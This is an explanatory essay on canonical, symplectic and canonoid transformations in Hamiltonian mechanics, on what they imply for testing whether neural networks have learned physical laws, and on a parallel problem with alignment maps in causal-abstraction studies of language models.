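These are Hamilton's equations with Hamiltonian K, whatever H was, exactly when MΩMᵀ = Ω. Inverting both sides gives the usual form of the condition,

MᵀΩM = Ω.

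A map that satisfies it at every state is *symplectic*, and a canonical transformation that does not change with time is a symplectic map.

For two small displacements a and b from the same state, aᵀΩb is the sum of the signed areas of the parallelograms they span in the plane of each position–momentum pair. The sign of each area depends on whether the turn from a to b in that plane is clockwise or anticlockwise. Geometrically, the condition means that a symplectic map leaves this sum unchanged.

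For a single position-momentum pair, this condition means that M has determinant 1. The change of variables that disguised the oscillator in the first section, u = q + p and v = p, meets it. Hamilton's equations with position u, momentum v and energy K = (u² − 2uv + 2v²)/2 reproduce the oscillator's motion, so the terms that looked like friction and driving come from a conserved energy.

With more than one position-momentum pair, preserving phase-space volume is no longer enough to make a map canonical. Let Q₁ = 2q₁ and Q₂ = q₂/2, with the momenta unchanged. This map preserves four-dimensional volume, but it doubles areas in the first pair and halves them in the second. Suppose the energy contains a coupling term cq₁q₂, which contributes −cq₂ to ṗ₁ and −cq₁ to ṗ₂. In the new variables, these contributions are −2cQ₂ and −cQ₁/2. If the new equations came from a single Hamiltonian, the derivative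 of ṗ₁ with respect to Q₂ would equal the derivative of ṗ₂ with respect to Q₁. These derivatives are −2c and −c/2, so the new equations do not have Hamilton's form.

A *generating function* F(q, P) of the old positions and the new momenta defines a map through the equations p = ∂F/∂q and Q = ∂F/∂P. If these equations determine Q and P smoothly from q and p, the map is automatically symplectic. For one position-momentum pair, F = g(q)P gives Q = g(q) and P = p/g′(q), so the map shrinks momentum where it stretches position. Li, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Canonical Transformation with Symplectic Flows*, build neural networks that carry out transformations of this type in many dimensions.

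### The oscillator in action–angle variables

A linear oscillator of mass m and angular frequency ω has the energy

H = p²/2m + mω²q²/2.

Its trajectories are ellipses, which suggests using an angle θ to say where on the ellipse the oscillator is and a second variable I to say which ellipse it is on. Set

q = √(2I/mω) sin θ,  p = √(2Imω) cos θ.

To check that the change is canonical, treat θ as the position and I as its momentum. The four partial derivatives are

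∂q/∂θ = √(2I/mω) cos θ,  ∂q/∂I = sin θ / √(2Imω),
∂p/∂θ = −√(2Imω) sin θ,  ∂p/∂I = √(mω/2I) cos θ.

The determinant is (∂q/∂θ)(∂p/∂I) − (∂q/∂I)(∂p/∂θ) = cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, as required. Substituting q and p into the energy gives

K = ωI cos²θ + ωI sin²θ = ωI.

Hamilton's equations in the new variables are therefore

θ̇ = ∂K/∂I = ω,  İ = −∂K/∂θ = 0.

In action-angle coordinates, the angle of a harmonic oscillator with mass m and angular frequency ω advances at a constant rate, and its *action* I never changes. Its trajectory in phase space is an ellipse with half-axes √(2I/mω) and √(2Imω), which encloses an area of 2πI. The transformation to these coordinates works for every state except rest, where the angle is undefined.

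A swinging pendulum also has an action and an angle, but its K is a nonlinear function of I, and the frequency dK/dI falls as the swing widens.

### Symplectic maps and equal energies

Two Hamiltonian systems with energies H and G are canonically equivalent if some time-independent map h is symplectic and satisfies G(h(x)) = H(x) up to an additive constant. Neither condition is enough alone, though discussions of learned physics often conflate them.

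The condition MᵀΩM = Ω does not involve H, so finding a symplectic map between two phase spaces gives no information about the motion in either. For example, the identity map is symplectic between any two systems on the same phase space, such as the pendulum and the linear oscillator.

The energy condition alone fails in a different way. Two oscillators with frequencies 1 and 2 have energies H = (p² + q²)/2 and G = (P² + 4Q²)/2. The map Q = q/2, P = p carries H to G exactly, yet the second oscillator oscillates twice as fast. The map halves areas, which accounts for the difference in speed. If both conditions hold, h carries the motion of one system to that of the other with the same timing, as derived above, so canonical equivalence implies smooth conjugacy.

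The architecture of Li and colleagues' networks guarantees the symplectic condition, so training targets the energy condition. At thermal equilibrium, the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. Training adjusts the map and the frequencies of a set of independent oscillators until the mapped equilibrium states of the physical system have the same distribution as those of the oscillators. It uses no timing information. Li and colleagues interpret the lowest learned frequencies as those of a molecule's slow collective motions, but the frequencies describe the real motion only as far as the energies match. No symplectic map could make the energies match exactly for a pendulum, because its period depends on the width of its swing.

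Both conditions assume that h does not depend on time. Wheeler remarks in *Not So Classical Mechanics* that time-dependent canonical transformations relate any two systems with the same number of degrees of freedom.

### Two oscillators with opposite signs of energy

Smooth conjugacy does not imply canonical equivalence. The simplest example has two uncoupled oscillators, with energies

H₁ = (p₁² + ω₁²q₁²)/2,  H₂ = (p₂² + ω₂²q₂²)/2.

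If the Hamiltonian is H₁ + H₂, the second oscillator obeys q̇₂ = p₂ and ṗ₂ = −ω₂²q₂. If it is H₁ − H₂, both signs change, giving q̇₂ = −p₂ and ṗ₂ = ω₂²q₂. Replacing p₂ by −p₂ turns one set of equations into the other and does not affect the first oscillator. The two systems are therefore smoothly conjugate, by a linear map that is its own inverse, and their positions follow the same curves at the same times.

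The flip is not symplectic, since it reverses the sign of areas in the second pair. No map can turn H₁ + H₂ into H₁ − H₂, even up to an additive constant, because their ranges differ. H₁ + H₂ is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, while H₁ − H₂ takes every real value.

A symplectic change of variables can bring any positive definite quadratic energy to a sum of terms μᵢ(qᵢ² + pᵢ²)/2 (*Williamson's theorem*). *On generalization of Williamson's theorem to real symmetric matrices* (2024) determines which other quadratic energies can be brought to this form, with μᵢ of either sign, and shows that the μᵢ are unique. The eigenvalues of the motion, ±iμᵢ, give the size of each μᵢ but lose its sign, so two systems can have all the same frequencies and still differ in their energies.

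This can arise in learning because a camera records positions but not momenta. *From the Equations of Motion to the Canonical Commutation Relations* (2010) uses a two-dimensional oscillator to show how different Lagrangians can define different momenta and Hamiltonians for the same motion of the positions. One such Lagrangian is the ordinary Lagrangian of the first oscillator minus that of the second, which gives p₂ = −q̇₂ and the energy H₁ − H₂. A network free to define its own momenta could learn this version, and no recording of the two oscillators' positions would be evidence against it.

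### Coupling and damping

The sign begins to matter once the oscillators interact. Give both the frequency 1 and add a weak coupling energy εq₁q₂. With H₁ + H₂, the positions obey

q̈₁ = −q₁ − εq₂,  q̈₂ = −q₂ − εq₁,

and the combined motion has two frequencies, √(1 + ε) and √(1 − ε). It stays bounded. With H₁ − H₂, the same calculation gives

q̈₁ = −q₁ − εq₂,  q̈₂ = −q₂ + εq₁.

The squared frequencies are now 1 + iε and 1 − iε. Their square roots have imaginary parts of about ±ε/2, so some motions grow exponentially at the rate ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the amplitude grows by a factor of e every 200 units of time, or about 32 cycles. The total energy stays constant because the first oscillator's gain cancels the increasingly negative energy of the second. An investigator might train on uncoupled oscillators and accept H₁ − H₂ because its forecasts are perfect. After adding a spring between the oscillators,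 the investigator would wrongly predict exponential growth.

The *Krein signature* of a mode (one of the independent oscillations of a linear system) records this sign. *Direct Characterization of Spectral Stability of Small Amplitude Periodic Waves* (2019) defines it as the sign of the mode's energy and uses the shape of the surfaces of constant energy to explain why it matters. If all the signs agree, these surfaces are closed, so small disturbances stay small. If the signs differ, the surfaces extend to infinity and the motion may follow them.

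When the frequencies are unequal, a weak coupling does not immediately destabilize the system, even if the signs differ. *Krein Signature in Hamiltonian and PT-symmetric Systems* (2017) notes that a small change to a Hamiltonian system cannot push a single, isolated imaginary eigenvalue off the imaginary axis. The system can therefore become unstable only when two eigenvalues meet. According to *The Krein Matrix* (2012), eigenvalues that meet away from zero can leave the axis only if their signatures are opposite. Otherwise, they pass through each other.

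Oscillators with frequencies 1 and 2 show the process. For H₁ − H₂ + εq₁q₂, the squared frequencies are

(5 ± √(9 − 4ε²))/2.

The squared frequencies start at 1 and 4, move towards each other as ε grows and meet at 2.5 when ε = 1.5. The motion is unstable for larger ε. For H₁ + H₂ + εq₁q₂ the minus sign under the root becomes a plus, so the frequencies move apart. That system also becomes unstable, at ε = 2, where the lower frequency reaches zero. *On the structure of the two-stream instability* (2016) notes that two positive-energy modes can destabilise a system if they collide at zero frequency. It therefore takes the signature to be the sign of the action, which is the energy divided by the frequency, where the frequency can be negative.

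Damping distinguishes positive-energy from negative-energy oscillators even without coupling. Friction that lowers the total energy makes an ordinary oscillation die away but makes a negative-energy oscillation grow, because that oscillation's energy falls as its amplitude rises. *Radial orbit instability as a dissipation-induced phenomenon* (2010) states the general theorem that a Hamiltonian system with finitely many degrees of freedom and a negative-energy mode becomes unstable under any kind of dissipation. The theorem goes back to work by Thomson and Tait in 1879. Real oscillators with friction both come to rest. To reproduce this, a model built on H₁ − H₂ would need a friction term that feeds energy into the second oscillator.

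Some real systems have negative energies, so an investigator cannot forbid them in a learned model. *From rotating fluid masses and Ziegler's paradox to Pontryagin- and Krein spaces* (2019) describes a rotating mass of fluid in which viscosity destabilises one mode and the loss of energy to radiation destabilises another. A learned model has to match the signs of the energies in the true system.

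### Canonoid transformations

A *canonoid* transformation preserves the form of Hamilton's equations for one particular Hamiltonian but, unlike a canonical transformation, need not do so for every Hamiltonian. The name dates from the 1970s, but Rastelli and Santoprete (2014), in *Canonoid and Poissonoid Transformations, Symmetries and BiHamiltonian Structures*, found the idea in the 1904 edition of Whittaker's textbook on mechanics.

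Polar coordinates show that a change of variables can yield Hamilton's equations for a particular system without being canonical. Take an oscillator with m = ω = 1 and set q = r sin θ and p = r cos θ, where r is the amplitude. The Jacobian determinant is r instead of 1, so the change is not canonical. The motion is still θ̇ = 1 and ṙ = 0, which are Hamilton's equations for K = r, with r as the momentum. If a network had learned amplitude and phase, its variables would therefore obey Hamilton's equations exactly, but with r as the Hamiltonian instead of the energy, r²/2.

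Changing to polar coordinates, with q = r sin θ and p = r cos θ, does not preserve the form of Hamilton's equations for a free particle with H = p²/2. In these coordinates its motion is θ̇ = cos²θ and ṙ = r sin θ cos θ. If a function K generated this motion through Hamilton's equations, ∂θ̇/∂θ and ∂ṙ/∂r would be the same mixed derivative of K with opposite signs, so they would add up to zero. Their sum is −sin θ cos θ, so there is no such K.

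For quadratic energies and linear maps, Rastelli and Santoprete reduce the question to matrices. Write the energy as xᵀSx/2 and the map as z = Ax, and let Γ = AᵀΩA. The map is canonoid for this energy exactly when

ΓΩS = SΩΓ.

A symplectic map has Γ = Ω and satisfies the equation for every S. The earlier map that doubled q₁ and halved q₂ satisfies it for uncoupled oscillators, with the new Hamiltonian 2H₁ + H₂/2, but not for oscillators that interact. Rastelli and Santoprete prove that the equation holds for every S only if Γ = aΩ for some nonzero constant a, in which case the new Hamiltonian is aH.

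A map that preserves the form of Hamilton's equations for every Hamiltonian can still multiply the symplectic form by a nonzero constant. Cariñena, Falceto and Rañada (2013), in *Canonoid transformations and master symmetries*, call this constant the *valence* and use "strictly canonical" only for maps with valence 1.

Testing only small changes of variables does not reliably identify canonoid transformations. *Canonical and Canonoid Transformations of Hamiltonian Systems on q-Cosymplectic and q-Contact Manifolds* (2026) gives an example of a continuous family of transformations that starts at the identity and preserves Hamilton's form to first order, but does not preserve it farther along the family.

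### Several Hamiltonians for one motion

Every canonoid transformation that is not canonical yields a second Hamiltonian description of the original motion. Cariñena and colleagues show this by translating the new description back into the old variables. The motion stays the same, but both the Hamiltonian and the rule for measuring areas change. In the old variables, the equations become

ẋ = J∇H′,

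where H′ is the new Hamiltonian and J is an antisymmetric matrix that replaces Ω. Physicists call J the *Poisson tensor*. For two uncoupled oscillators, any combination c₁H₁ + c₂H₂ with nonzero coefficients can serve as H′, provided J divides the entries for the first pair by c₁ and those for the second by c₂. H₁ − H₂ is the case c₁ = 1, c₂ = −1.

This freedom comes from symmetries. Doubling the swing of the second oscillator turns one possible motion into another, but it multiplies areas in the second position-momentum pair by four, so it is not symplectic. *Non-symplectic symmetries and bi-Hamiltonian structures of the rational Harmonic Oscillator* explains how any such symmetry of the motion produces another Hamiltonian. If the symmetry only multiplies all areas by the same constant, the new description is trivial.

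A system with more symmetry has more Hamiltonian descriptions. In *A continuum of Hamiltonian structures for the two-dimensional isotropic harmonic oscillator*, Romero and Zamora study a weight that oscillates with the same frequency in every direction of a plane. They find infinitely many pairs of Hamiltonian and Poisson tensor that give its equations of motion, including one whose Hamiltonian is proportional to the angular momentum. To choose among them, they use facts that a recording of the oscillator alone does not contain. The angular momentum description stops making sense if the springs become so weak that the weight moves freely. The other alternatives do not treat all directions alike, which leaves only the usual energy.

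Even a free particle can be described by more than one Lagrangian. Wheeler considers Lagrangians that are arbitrary functions of the speed. For motion along a line, the Lagrangian v⁴/4 gives momentum v³ and energy 3v⁴/4, and the particle still moves at constant velocity. Wheeler notes that the usual Lagrangian is the only one that respects Galilean invariance, the principle that the laws are the same for observers in uniform motion relative to each other.

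Interactions can also remove the ambiguity. The *Pais–Uhlenbeck oscillator*, which physicists use as a test case for theories with higher time derivatives, obeys

d⁴q/dt⁴ + (ω₁² + ω₂²) d²q/dt² + ω₁²ω₂²q = 0.

If the two frequencies of the Pais-Uhlenbeck oscillator differ, its solutions are sums of two ordinary oscillations, but its standard Hamiltonian, in suitable canonical variables, is a difference of two oscillator energies. Felski, Fring and Turner (2025), in *Lie symmetries and ghost-free representations of the Pais-Uhlenbeck model*, construct Hamiltonians that are always positive and generate the same motion, but only with a different Poisson tensor. If the frequencies are equal, some solutions contain terms like t sin ωt, which grow without limit. *Spectrum-generating algebra and intertwiners of the resonant Pais-Uhlenbeck oscillator* (2026) finds that this construction then yields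 no positive Hamiltonian. No positive quadratic Hamiltonian could exist in this case, because its conservation would keep the motion bounded.

Turner (2025), in *Bi-Hamiltonian Structures and Equivalent Representations of the Pais-Uhlenbeck Model*, adds an interaction potential to the oscillator. Only the standard Poisson tensor then works, so no description with a positive Hamiltonian remains. In simulations with frequencies 1 and 2 and a potential proportional to q⁴, the motion stays bounded at weak coupling and becomes unbounded above a threshold. The positive Hamiltonian described the free motion correctly but did not indicate how the interaction would change it.

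### Requirements on a network's coordinates

Suppose a network has learned the true law exactly, in latent variables z = h(x) with h smooth and invertible. Its latent dynamics then satisfy ż = J∇K, where J = MΩMᵀ, M is the Jacobian of h, and K is the true energy written in latent variables. This follows from smooth conjugacy alone. Also requiring the latent variables to be canonical, so that J = Ω, restricts only the choice of coordinates, not the law.

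A perfect model can fail that requirement. Suppose a spring joins two bodies with masses 1 and 2, and a network represents them by their positions and velocities, which determine the motion completely. Velocity is momentum divided by mass, so changing from momenta to velocities preserves areas in the first body's position-momentum plane and halves them in the second's. The spring force accelerates the lighter body twice as much as the heavier one, and no function K can generate these accelerations if the velocities are treated as momenta. Multiplying each velocity by the body's mass would meet the requirement without changing any predictions.

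If the masses are equal, using velocities instead of momenta divides every area by the same number, which is the harmless constant factor. Switching from metres to centimetres or from kilograms to grams has the same effect, and changing the unit of time only multiplies the Hamiltonian by a constant. A fair test should therefore accept MᵀΩM = aΩ, as long as a is the same for all pairs and all states. Even a = −1 is harmless, because it results from reversing all the momenta at once, which turns H into −H and leaves the motion of the positions unchanged. Reversing only some of the momenta changes the relative signs of the modes, as in H₁ − H₂.

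Sometimes a law does not determine the units. For a planet orbiting the Sun, multiplying positions by 4 and momenta by ½ doubles every area in phase space. The result is the same law running eight times as fast, because by Kepler's third law an orbit four times as large normally takes eight times as long. *Scaling symmetries and canonoid transformations in Hamiltonian systems* (2023) treats such scalings in general. A network trained on orbits without known units of length and time could differ from the textbook law by a scaling like this and be equally correct.

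The canonical test is more informative for a network that supplies its own Hamiltonian and its own pairing of positions with momenta, because such a network specifies the energy. It passes if h maps its pairing and its Hamiltonian to the true ones, up to a common change of units. A network that had learned H₁ − H₂ for two ordinary oscillators would fail, even with perfect forecasts. Researchers have used a score called SyMetric to check the pairing in trained networks.

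Rescaling the data can distort the result of such a test. Engineers routinely divide each input coordinate by its standard deviation. Over many cycles, the position of an oscillator with action I has standard deviation √(I/mω) and its momentum has standard deviation √(Imω), so the rescaling divides areas in its position-momentum plane by I. If two oscillators in the recording have actions 1 and 10, the rescaling multiplies their areas by 1 and 1/10. A network that learned the rescaled motion exactly would then fail the canonical test, even if the test allowed all areas to be scaled by a common constant, unless the investigator first restored the original scales.

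## When a change of coordinates can make any two systems match

A change of coordinates that turns one system into another is evidence that they share a law only if no such change connects systems with different laws. But if the change only has to work in a small region, or can vary with time, even a canonical transformation can turn a freely moving particle into a weight on a spring. An investigator who allowed such changes could report that a network had learned the spring's law "up to a choice of coordinates" regardless of what it had learned.

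### Straightening the flow

Around any state of a smooth flow that is not a fixed point, there are coordinates in which one coordinate increases at rate 1 and the others stay constant. This is the *flow-box theorem*. To build these coordinates, we place a small surface through the state so that trajectories cut across it. We then label each nearby state by the point where its trajectory crosses the surface and the time since the crossing. As the system moves, the time increases at rate 1 and the crossing point stays the same. Any two smooth systems of the same dimension are therefore smoothly conjugate near states that are not fixed points.

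For a Hamiltonian system, these coordinates can also be canonical. The energy is one of the momenta, the time label is its matching position, and all the other positions and momenta stay constant.

A free particle of mass 1 has H = p²/2, so q̇ = p and ṗ = 0. While it moves to the right (p > 0), set

Q = q/p,  P = p²/2.

Q is the time since the particle passed q = 0, and P is its energy. The Jacobian determinant is (1/p)·p = 1, so the change is canonical. For an oscillator with mass and frequency 1, the angle θ and the action I already behave this way, since θ̇ = 1 and I is the energy. Setting θ = Q and I = P therefore translates the particle into the oscillator. In ordinary positions and momenta the translation is

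h(q, p) = (p sin(q/p), p cos(q/p)).

The map h(q, p) = (p sin(q/p), p cos(q/p)) takes the motion of a free particle to that of a harmonic oscillator. After a time t the particle has moved to q + pt, so q/p has grown by t, and the first component of h is p sin(q/p + t), which is how an oscillator moves. The map is symplectic, does not depend on time and turns the particle's energy into the oscillator's. The two systems would be canonically equivalent if h were invertible, but it sends (q, p) and (q + 2πp, p) to the same oscillator state. It is one-to-one only on a strip such as −πp < q < πp, which the particle crosses in a time 2π, one period of the oscillator.

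If every recording of a weight on a spring starts as the weight passes the middle moving right and stops three quarters of a cycle later, a free particle in suitable canonical coordinates fits the recordings as well as a spring does. The difference appears only when the weight returns to an earlier state, which a moving free particle never does, or when it stays at rest, where the theorem does not apply.

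### Maps that change with time

A map that may change with time escapes both limits. Let A and B be flows on the same phase space, and let both be *complete*, meaning that every motion continues through all past and future time. Write Aₜ(x) for the state that A reaches from x after a time t, and define

hₜ = Bₜ∘A₋ₜ.

This map runs A backwards for a time t and then runs B forwards for the same time. A motion of A that starts at x has reached Aₜ(x) at time t, and

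hₜ(Aₜ(x)) = Bₜ(A₋ₜ(Aₜ(x))) = Bₜ(x),

which is where B would have taken the same starting state. Every trajectory of A becomes a trajectory of B, at all times and over the whole phase space. The inverse is Aₜ∘B₋ₜ. If A and B are Hamiltonian, hₜ is canonical at each time, because a Hamiltonian flow is itself a symplectic map and combining symplectic maps gives another. This is the construction behind Wheeler's remark that time-dependent canonical transformations relate any two systems with the same number of degrees of freedom. Completeness does exclude some systems, such as a body that falls straight into a point-like sun and reaches infinite speed in a finite time.

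For the free particle and the oscillator,

Aₜ(q, p) = (q + pt, p),
Bₜ(q, p) = (q cos t + p sin t, p cos t − q sin t),

so hₜ takes (q, p) to

Q = q cos t + p(sin t − t cos t),
P = −q sin t + p(cos t + t sin t).

The determinant is cos²t + sin²t = 1, since the terms with a factor of t cancel. As a check, if both systems start at (0, 1), then at t = π the particle is at (π, 1), which the map takes to Q = −π + π = 0 and P = −1. The oscillator has completed half a cycle and is also at (0, −1).

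At t = 0 the map does not change any state. At later times it turns the particle's straight path into a loop, and to do this it must contain the full solutions of both systems. The same construction works for any two complete flows, so finding such a match gives no information about either of them.

### Hamilton–Jacobi Networks

If B is a system in which nothing moves, hₜ reduces to A₋ₜ, which sends each state back to the start of its trajectory. *Hamilton–Jacobi theory* is a classical method that solves problems in mechanics by finding canonical transformations of this kind. In the new variables the Hamiltonian is zero, so nothing changes. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) train neural networks to carry out such a transformation.

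They prove that it must have the form

Ψ(z, t) = Ψ₀(φ(z, −t)),

where z is the state at time t, φ(z, −t) is the state a time t earlier, and Ψ₀ is a canonical map that does not depend on time. Take a motion that starts at z₀ and reaches z at time t. Since Ψ is constant along the motion, Ψ(z, t) equals its starting value Ψ₀(z₀), and z₀ is φ(z, −t). Conversely, any canonical Ψ₀ gives a suitable transformation.

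Such a transformation exists even for chaotic systems. A system with n degrees of freedom is *integrable* if it has n independent conserved quantities that depend only on the state and meet a further compatibility condition, and many systems have too few. The components of Ψ, however, may also depend on time. For the free particle, one of them is q − pt, which stays constant because it is the particle's position at time zero. Every complete flow has 2n such quantities, since every motion has a starting state. They identify the trajectory, but their existence gives no information about the law.

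The encoder passes a state and a time through ten layers. Each layer shifts the momenta by an amount that depends on the positions and the time, then shifts the positions by an amount that depends on the new momenta and the time. The shifts are gradients of learned functions, so every layer is symplectic regardless of which functions it learns. The decoder is the encoder's exact inverse. In training, the network encodes one observation from a trajectory segment, decodes the result at the other times in the segment, and updates its parameters to reduce the prediction error.

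This training does not specify which quantities to conserve. On the training data, however, the prediction error is zero exactly when all observations from a segment have the same latent state. An invertible decoder can make the same prediction for the same moment only if it starts from the same latent state. When the error is not zero, it and the drift of the latent states still bound each other, up to factors that depend on how much the encoder and decoder stretch distances.

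Saltzis and Tefas trained three networks on each of three frictionless systems: a weight on a spring, a pendulum, and the Hénon–Heiles system, in which a particle moves in a two-dimensional well and can behave chaotically. To measure drift, they decoded every latent state at time zero, which gives the network's estimate of the segment's starting state. They divided the typical error in this estimate by the typical distance the system had moved. An encoder that ignored time would score 100%. The table gives the range of the three networks' medians on trajectories not used in training.

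| System | Drift at the training energies | Drift at higher energies | Polynomial degree used to recover the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a spring | 2.3–3.0% | 3.6–4.9% | 2 |
| Pendulum | 3.8–6.5% | 20–22% | 3 |
| Hénon–Heiles | 9.1–14% | 29–31% | 4 |

At the degrees shown, a polynomial in the latent variables accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the energy, while a linear formula accounted for almost none. For the spring and the pendulum, linear formulas were enough to recover the sine and cosine of the starting phase.

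Another test held a state fixed and changed only the clock reading. If the weight reaches the same point at a later time, it must have started earlier in its cycle, so the recovered starting phase should decrease with the clock reading at a rate equal to the system's frequency. For the spring, this rate was between 0.998 and 1.001, close to the true value of 1. For the pendulum, the typical error was only about 1.3%, but the recovered frequency missed most of the slowdown as energy increased. The true frequency falls from 1.623 to 1.551 across the training energies, a drop of 0.072, while the recovered frequency dropped by only 0.007 to 0.016. This slowdown distinguishes a pendulum from a linear oscillator. It is unclear from these measurements whether the latent states lacked the slowdown or the linear formula for the phase reduced it.

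For longer forecasts, the network encodes its own prediction at the end of each segment and starts again from there. On the three frictionless systems, its errors were lower in five of six comparisons with a published model that also learns conserved quantities, and similar in the sixth. It did worse than that model on a real pendulum with air resistance, with a mean squared error of 0.098 against 0.017. Friction shrinks areas in phase space, which no canonical map can do, so neither model could reproduce the decay.

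The training leaves Ψ₀, which Saltzis and Tefas call the *frame*, undetermined. Encoding at time t and decoding at time t′ gives

Ψ⁻¹(Ψ(z, t), t′) = φ(z, t′ − t),

in which Ψ₀ has cancelled. More generally, apply any time-independent canonical map S after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder. The two cancel in every prediction, even in a network that has learned nothing, so prediction error cannot favour one frame over another. In practice rounding can. Saltzis and Tefas built a frame that would leave every forecast unchanged in exact arithmetic but multiplied the error of long forecasts by 144 on a real computer.

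The latent states of these networks are not enough to tell which law a network has learned. A network that had perfectly learned the free particle and one that had perfectly learned the oscillator would both have latent states that stay constant over time. Encoding with the particle's network and decoding with the oscillator's would give Bₜ∘k∘A₋ₜ, which is the construction above with a fixed map k in the middle. The law is contained in how the encoder changes with the clock time t, and the predictions φ(z, t′ − t) are the way to examine it without depending on a choice of coordinates.

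### Matching any network to any algorithm

A similar problem arises in research on language models. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a neural network carries out a given algorithm. To test a proposed algorithm, investigators run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. They then check whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce if one of its variables were swapped in the same way. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which it does. Because a variable may be spread over many neurons, they first apply an invertible *alignment map* to a layer's activity and swap coordinates of the result.

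Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment maps can be any bijections, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
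- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof builds a separate bijection for each layer. Real inputs produce only countably many patterns of activity, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The bijection can therefore make each coordinate alone identify the whole pattern, and so determine the value of any variable the algorithm might need. Swapping coordinates between runs then creates combinations that no input produces. The alignment map can send these combinations anywhere, so the proof makes the map itself carry out the algorithm by sending each combination to a pattern from which the network gives the output the algorithm calls for.

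Such maps need not be continuous, and proving that they exist does not mean that anyone could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible but well-behaved maps made from reversible neural networks. Their language task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

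With the flexible maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that gives the right answers. On a simpler task, deciding whether pairs of inputs were equal, a small random network scored over 80%. But accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm for that task, which copies the first input before computing the answer, probably because even the flexible maps were not flexible enough.

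Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect score on the largest Pythia model only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network, and there is no principled way to choose how much to restrict the maps.

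The separate maps for each layer resemble maps that change with time, though this is an inference, not a result of Sutter and colleagues. Suppose that each layer of a network and each step of an algorithm is invertible, and let k be any map for the input layer. The map for each later layer can then undo the network's steps so far, apply k, and carry out the same number of the algorithm's steps. This is Bₜ∘k∘A₋ₜ with layers in place of times.

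Interventions on the whole state do not expose the trick in either setting. If someone replaces A's state by z at time s, A continues to Aₜ₋ₛ(z), and

hₜ(Aₜ₋ₛ(z)) = Bₜ(A₋ₛ(z)) = Bₜ₋ₛ(hₛ(z)).

This is how B would continue from the translated state hₛ(z). A false match of this kind therefore correctly predicts even what would have happened if the state had been different.

The comparison covers only part of the problem, because Sutter and colleagues intervened at a single layer in the language experiments, so one flexible map was enough to produce the perfect scores. The physical case also allows a stricter test. When a network applies the same latent rule at every step, it is reasonable to require the same alignment map at every step too. That requirement would be hard to justify across the layers of a transformer, which have different weights.

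### Restricting the map

Requiring a time-independent map rules out hₜ = Bₜ∘k∘A₋ₜ unless k is already a conjugacy, because hₜ is the same at all times exactly when k∘Aₜ = Bₜ∘k. Higgins, Jaegle and colleagues (2021) make this restriction in *SyMetric*, a test that fits a map from a network's latent states to the true positions and momenta and checks whether the map is symplectic.

The flow box still meets this restriction, because it uses a single map. To exclude it, the region must include many trajectories, as well as fixed points or complete cycles, where invariants such as the period can rule out a match. A pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees on each side has a period of about 7.42 in the units used earlier. A linear oscillator with angular frequency 0.847 has the same period, so a smooth map can match the two loops point by point, at all times. Distinguishing the pendulum from a linear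 oscillator therefore requires other swings, with other periods. Even those swings do not help if the investigator may fit a new map to each trajectory, because each swing has a linear oscillator that matches it.

Even a single time-independent map that matches two systems at all states and times may tell us little about whether they are alike if it can be discontinuous. For example, a damped oscillator and a ball on top of a hill, which obeys q̇ = p and ṗ = q, each have one resting state, and all their other trajectories go on forever without repeating. We can therefore match the two resting states, pair the other trajectories arbitrarily, pick a starting point on each, and match states that are the same amount of time before or after those points. The result is a bijection that commutes exactly with the motion, although the oscillator settles down and nearly every motion of the ball runs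 off to infinity. Requiring the map and its inverse to be continuous rules out such a match, because a continuous conjugacy preserves stability.

A limit on complexity is harder to justify. Higgins and colleagues found that even small neural networks, fitted with a penalty on large weights, often overfitted, learning needlessly complicated maps that were not symplectic even where a symplectic map existed. The researchers fixed this by using at least a thousand times as many data points as the network had parameters. As an alternative that needs only a hundred labelled trajectories, they fitted polynomials, starting at degree 1 and raising the degree, up to 5, until the fit was good enough.

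The complexity of a map depends on the coordinates chosen for its inputs and outputs. In a Hamilton–Jacobi network, the energy could be an extremely complicated function of the latent variables without affecting the predictions. Yet all the networks that Saltzis and Tefas trained learned coordinates in which low-degree polynomials recovered the energy. They attribute this to some bias in the model or the training, but have not isolated its source. If a polynomial test failed on another network, that network might have learned a different law, or the same law in less convenient coordinates.

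Testing on held-out data can show that a map has memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build their response to the theorem on this point. They see the theorem as a stronger version of an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They are willing to accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but not that every such match is explanatory. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new cases. If a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by first comparing the pictures within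 each pair, the child should also succeed with arrows in place of faces, whereas a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect success with the new pictures.

Accurate prediction on held-out data is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network has learned a physical law. The coordinate change that turns the free particle into the oscillator is exact, so it works on every new trajectory and at every later time. Testing on held-out data therefore cannot show that the oscillator's law comes from the coordinate change.

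A control with random networks can show whether a method's maps are too flexible. If F is an untrained latent rule that happens to be invertible, and G is one step of the true law, then the map Gⁿ∘k∘F⁻ⁿ matches them perfectly after any number of steps n, where k is the initial map from latent states to physical states. A method that admits such maps gives the untrained network a perfect score, so its score for the trained network is not evidence that the network has learned the law. The perfect scores on random language models point to the same problem. A second control is to try matching the trained network to a law known to be wrong, such as a linear oscillator for a network trained on wide pendulum swings. If the method accepts that law as well, its maps are too flexible.

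### A clock in the latent state

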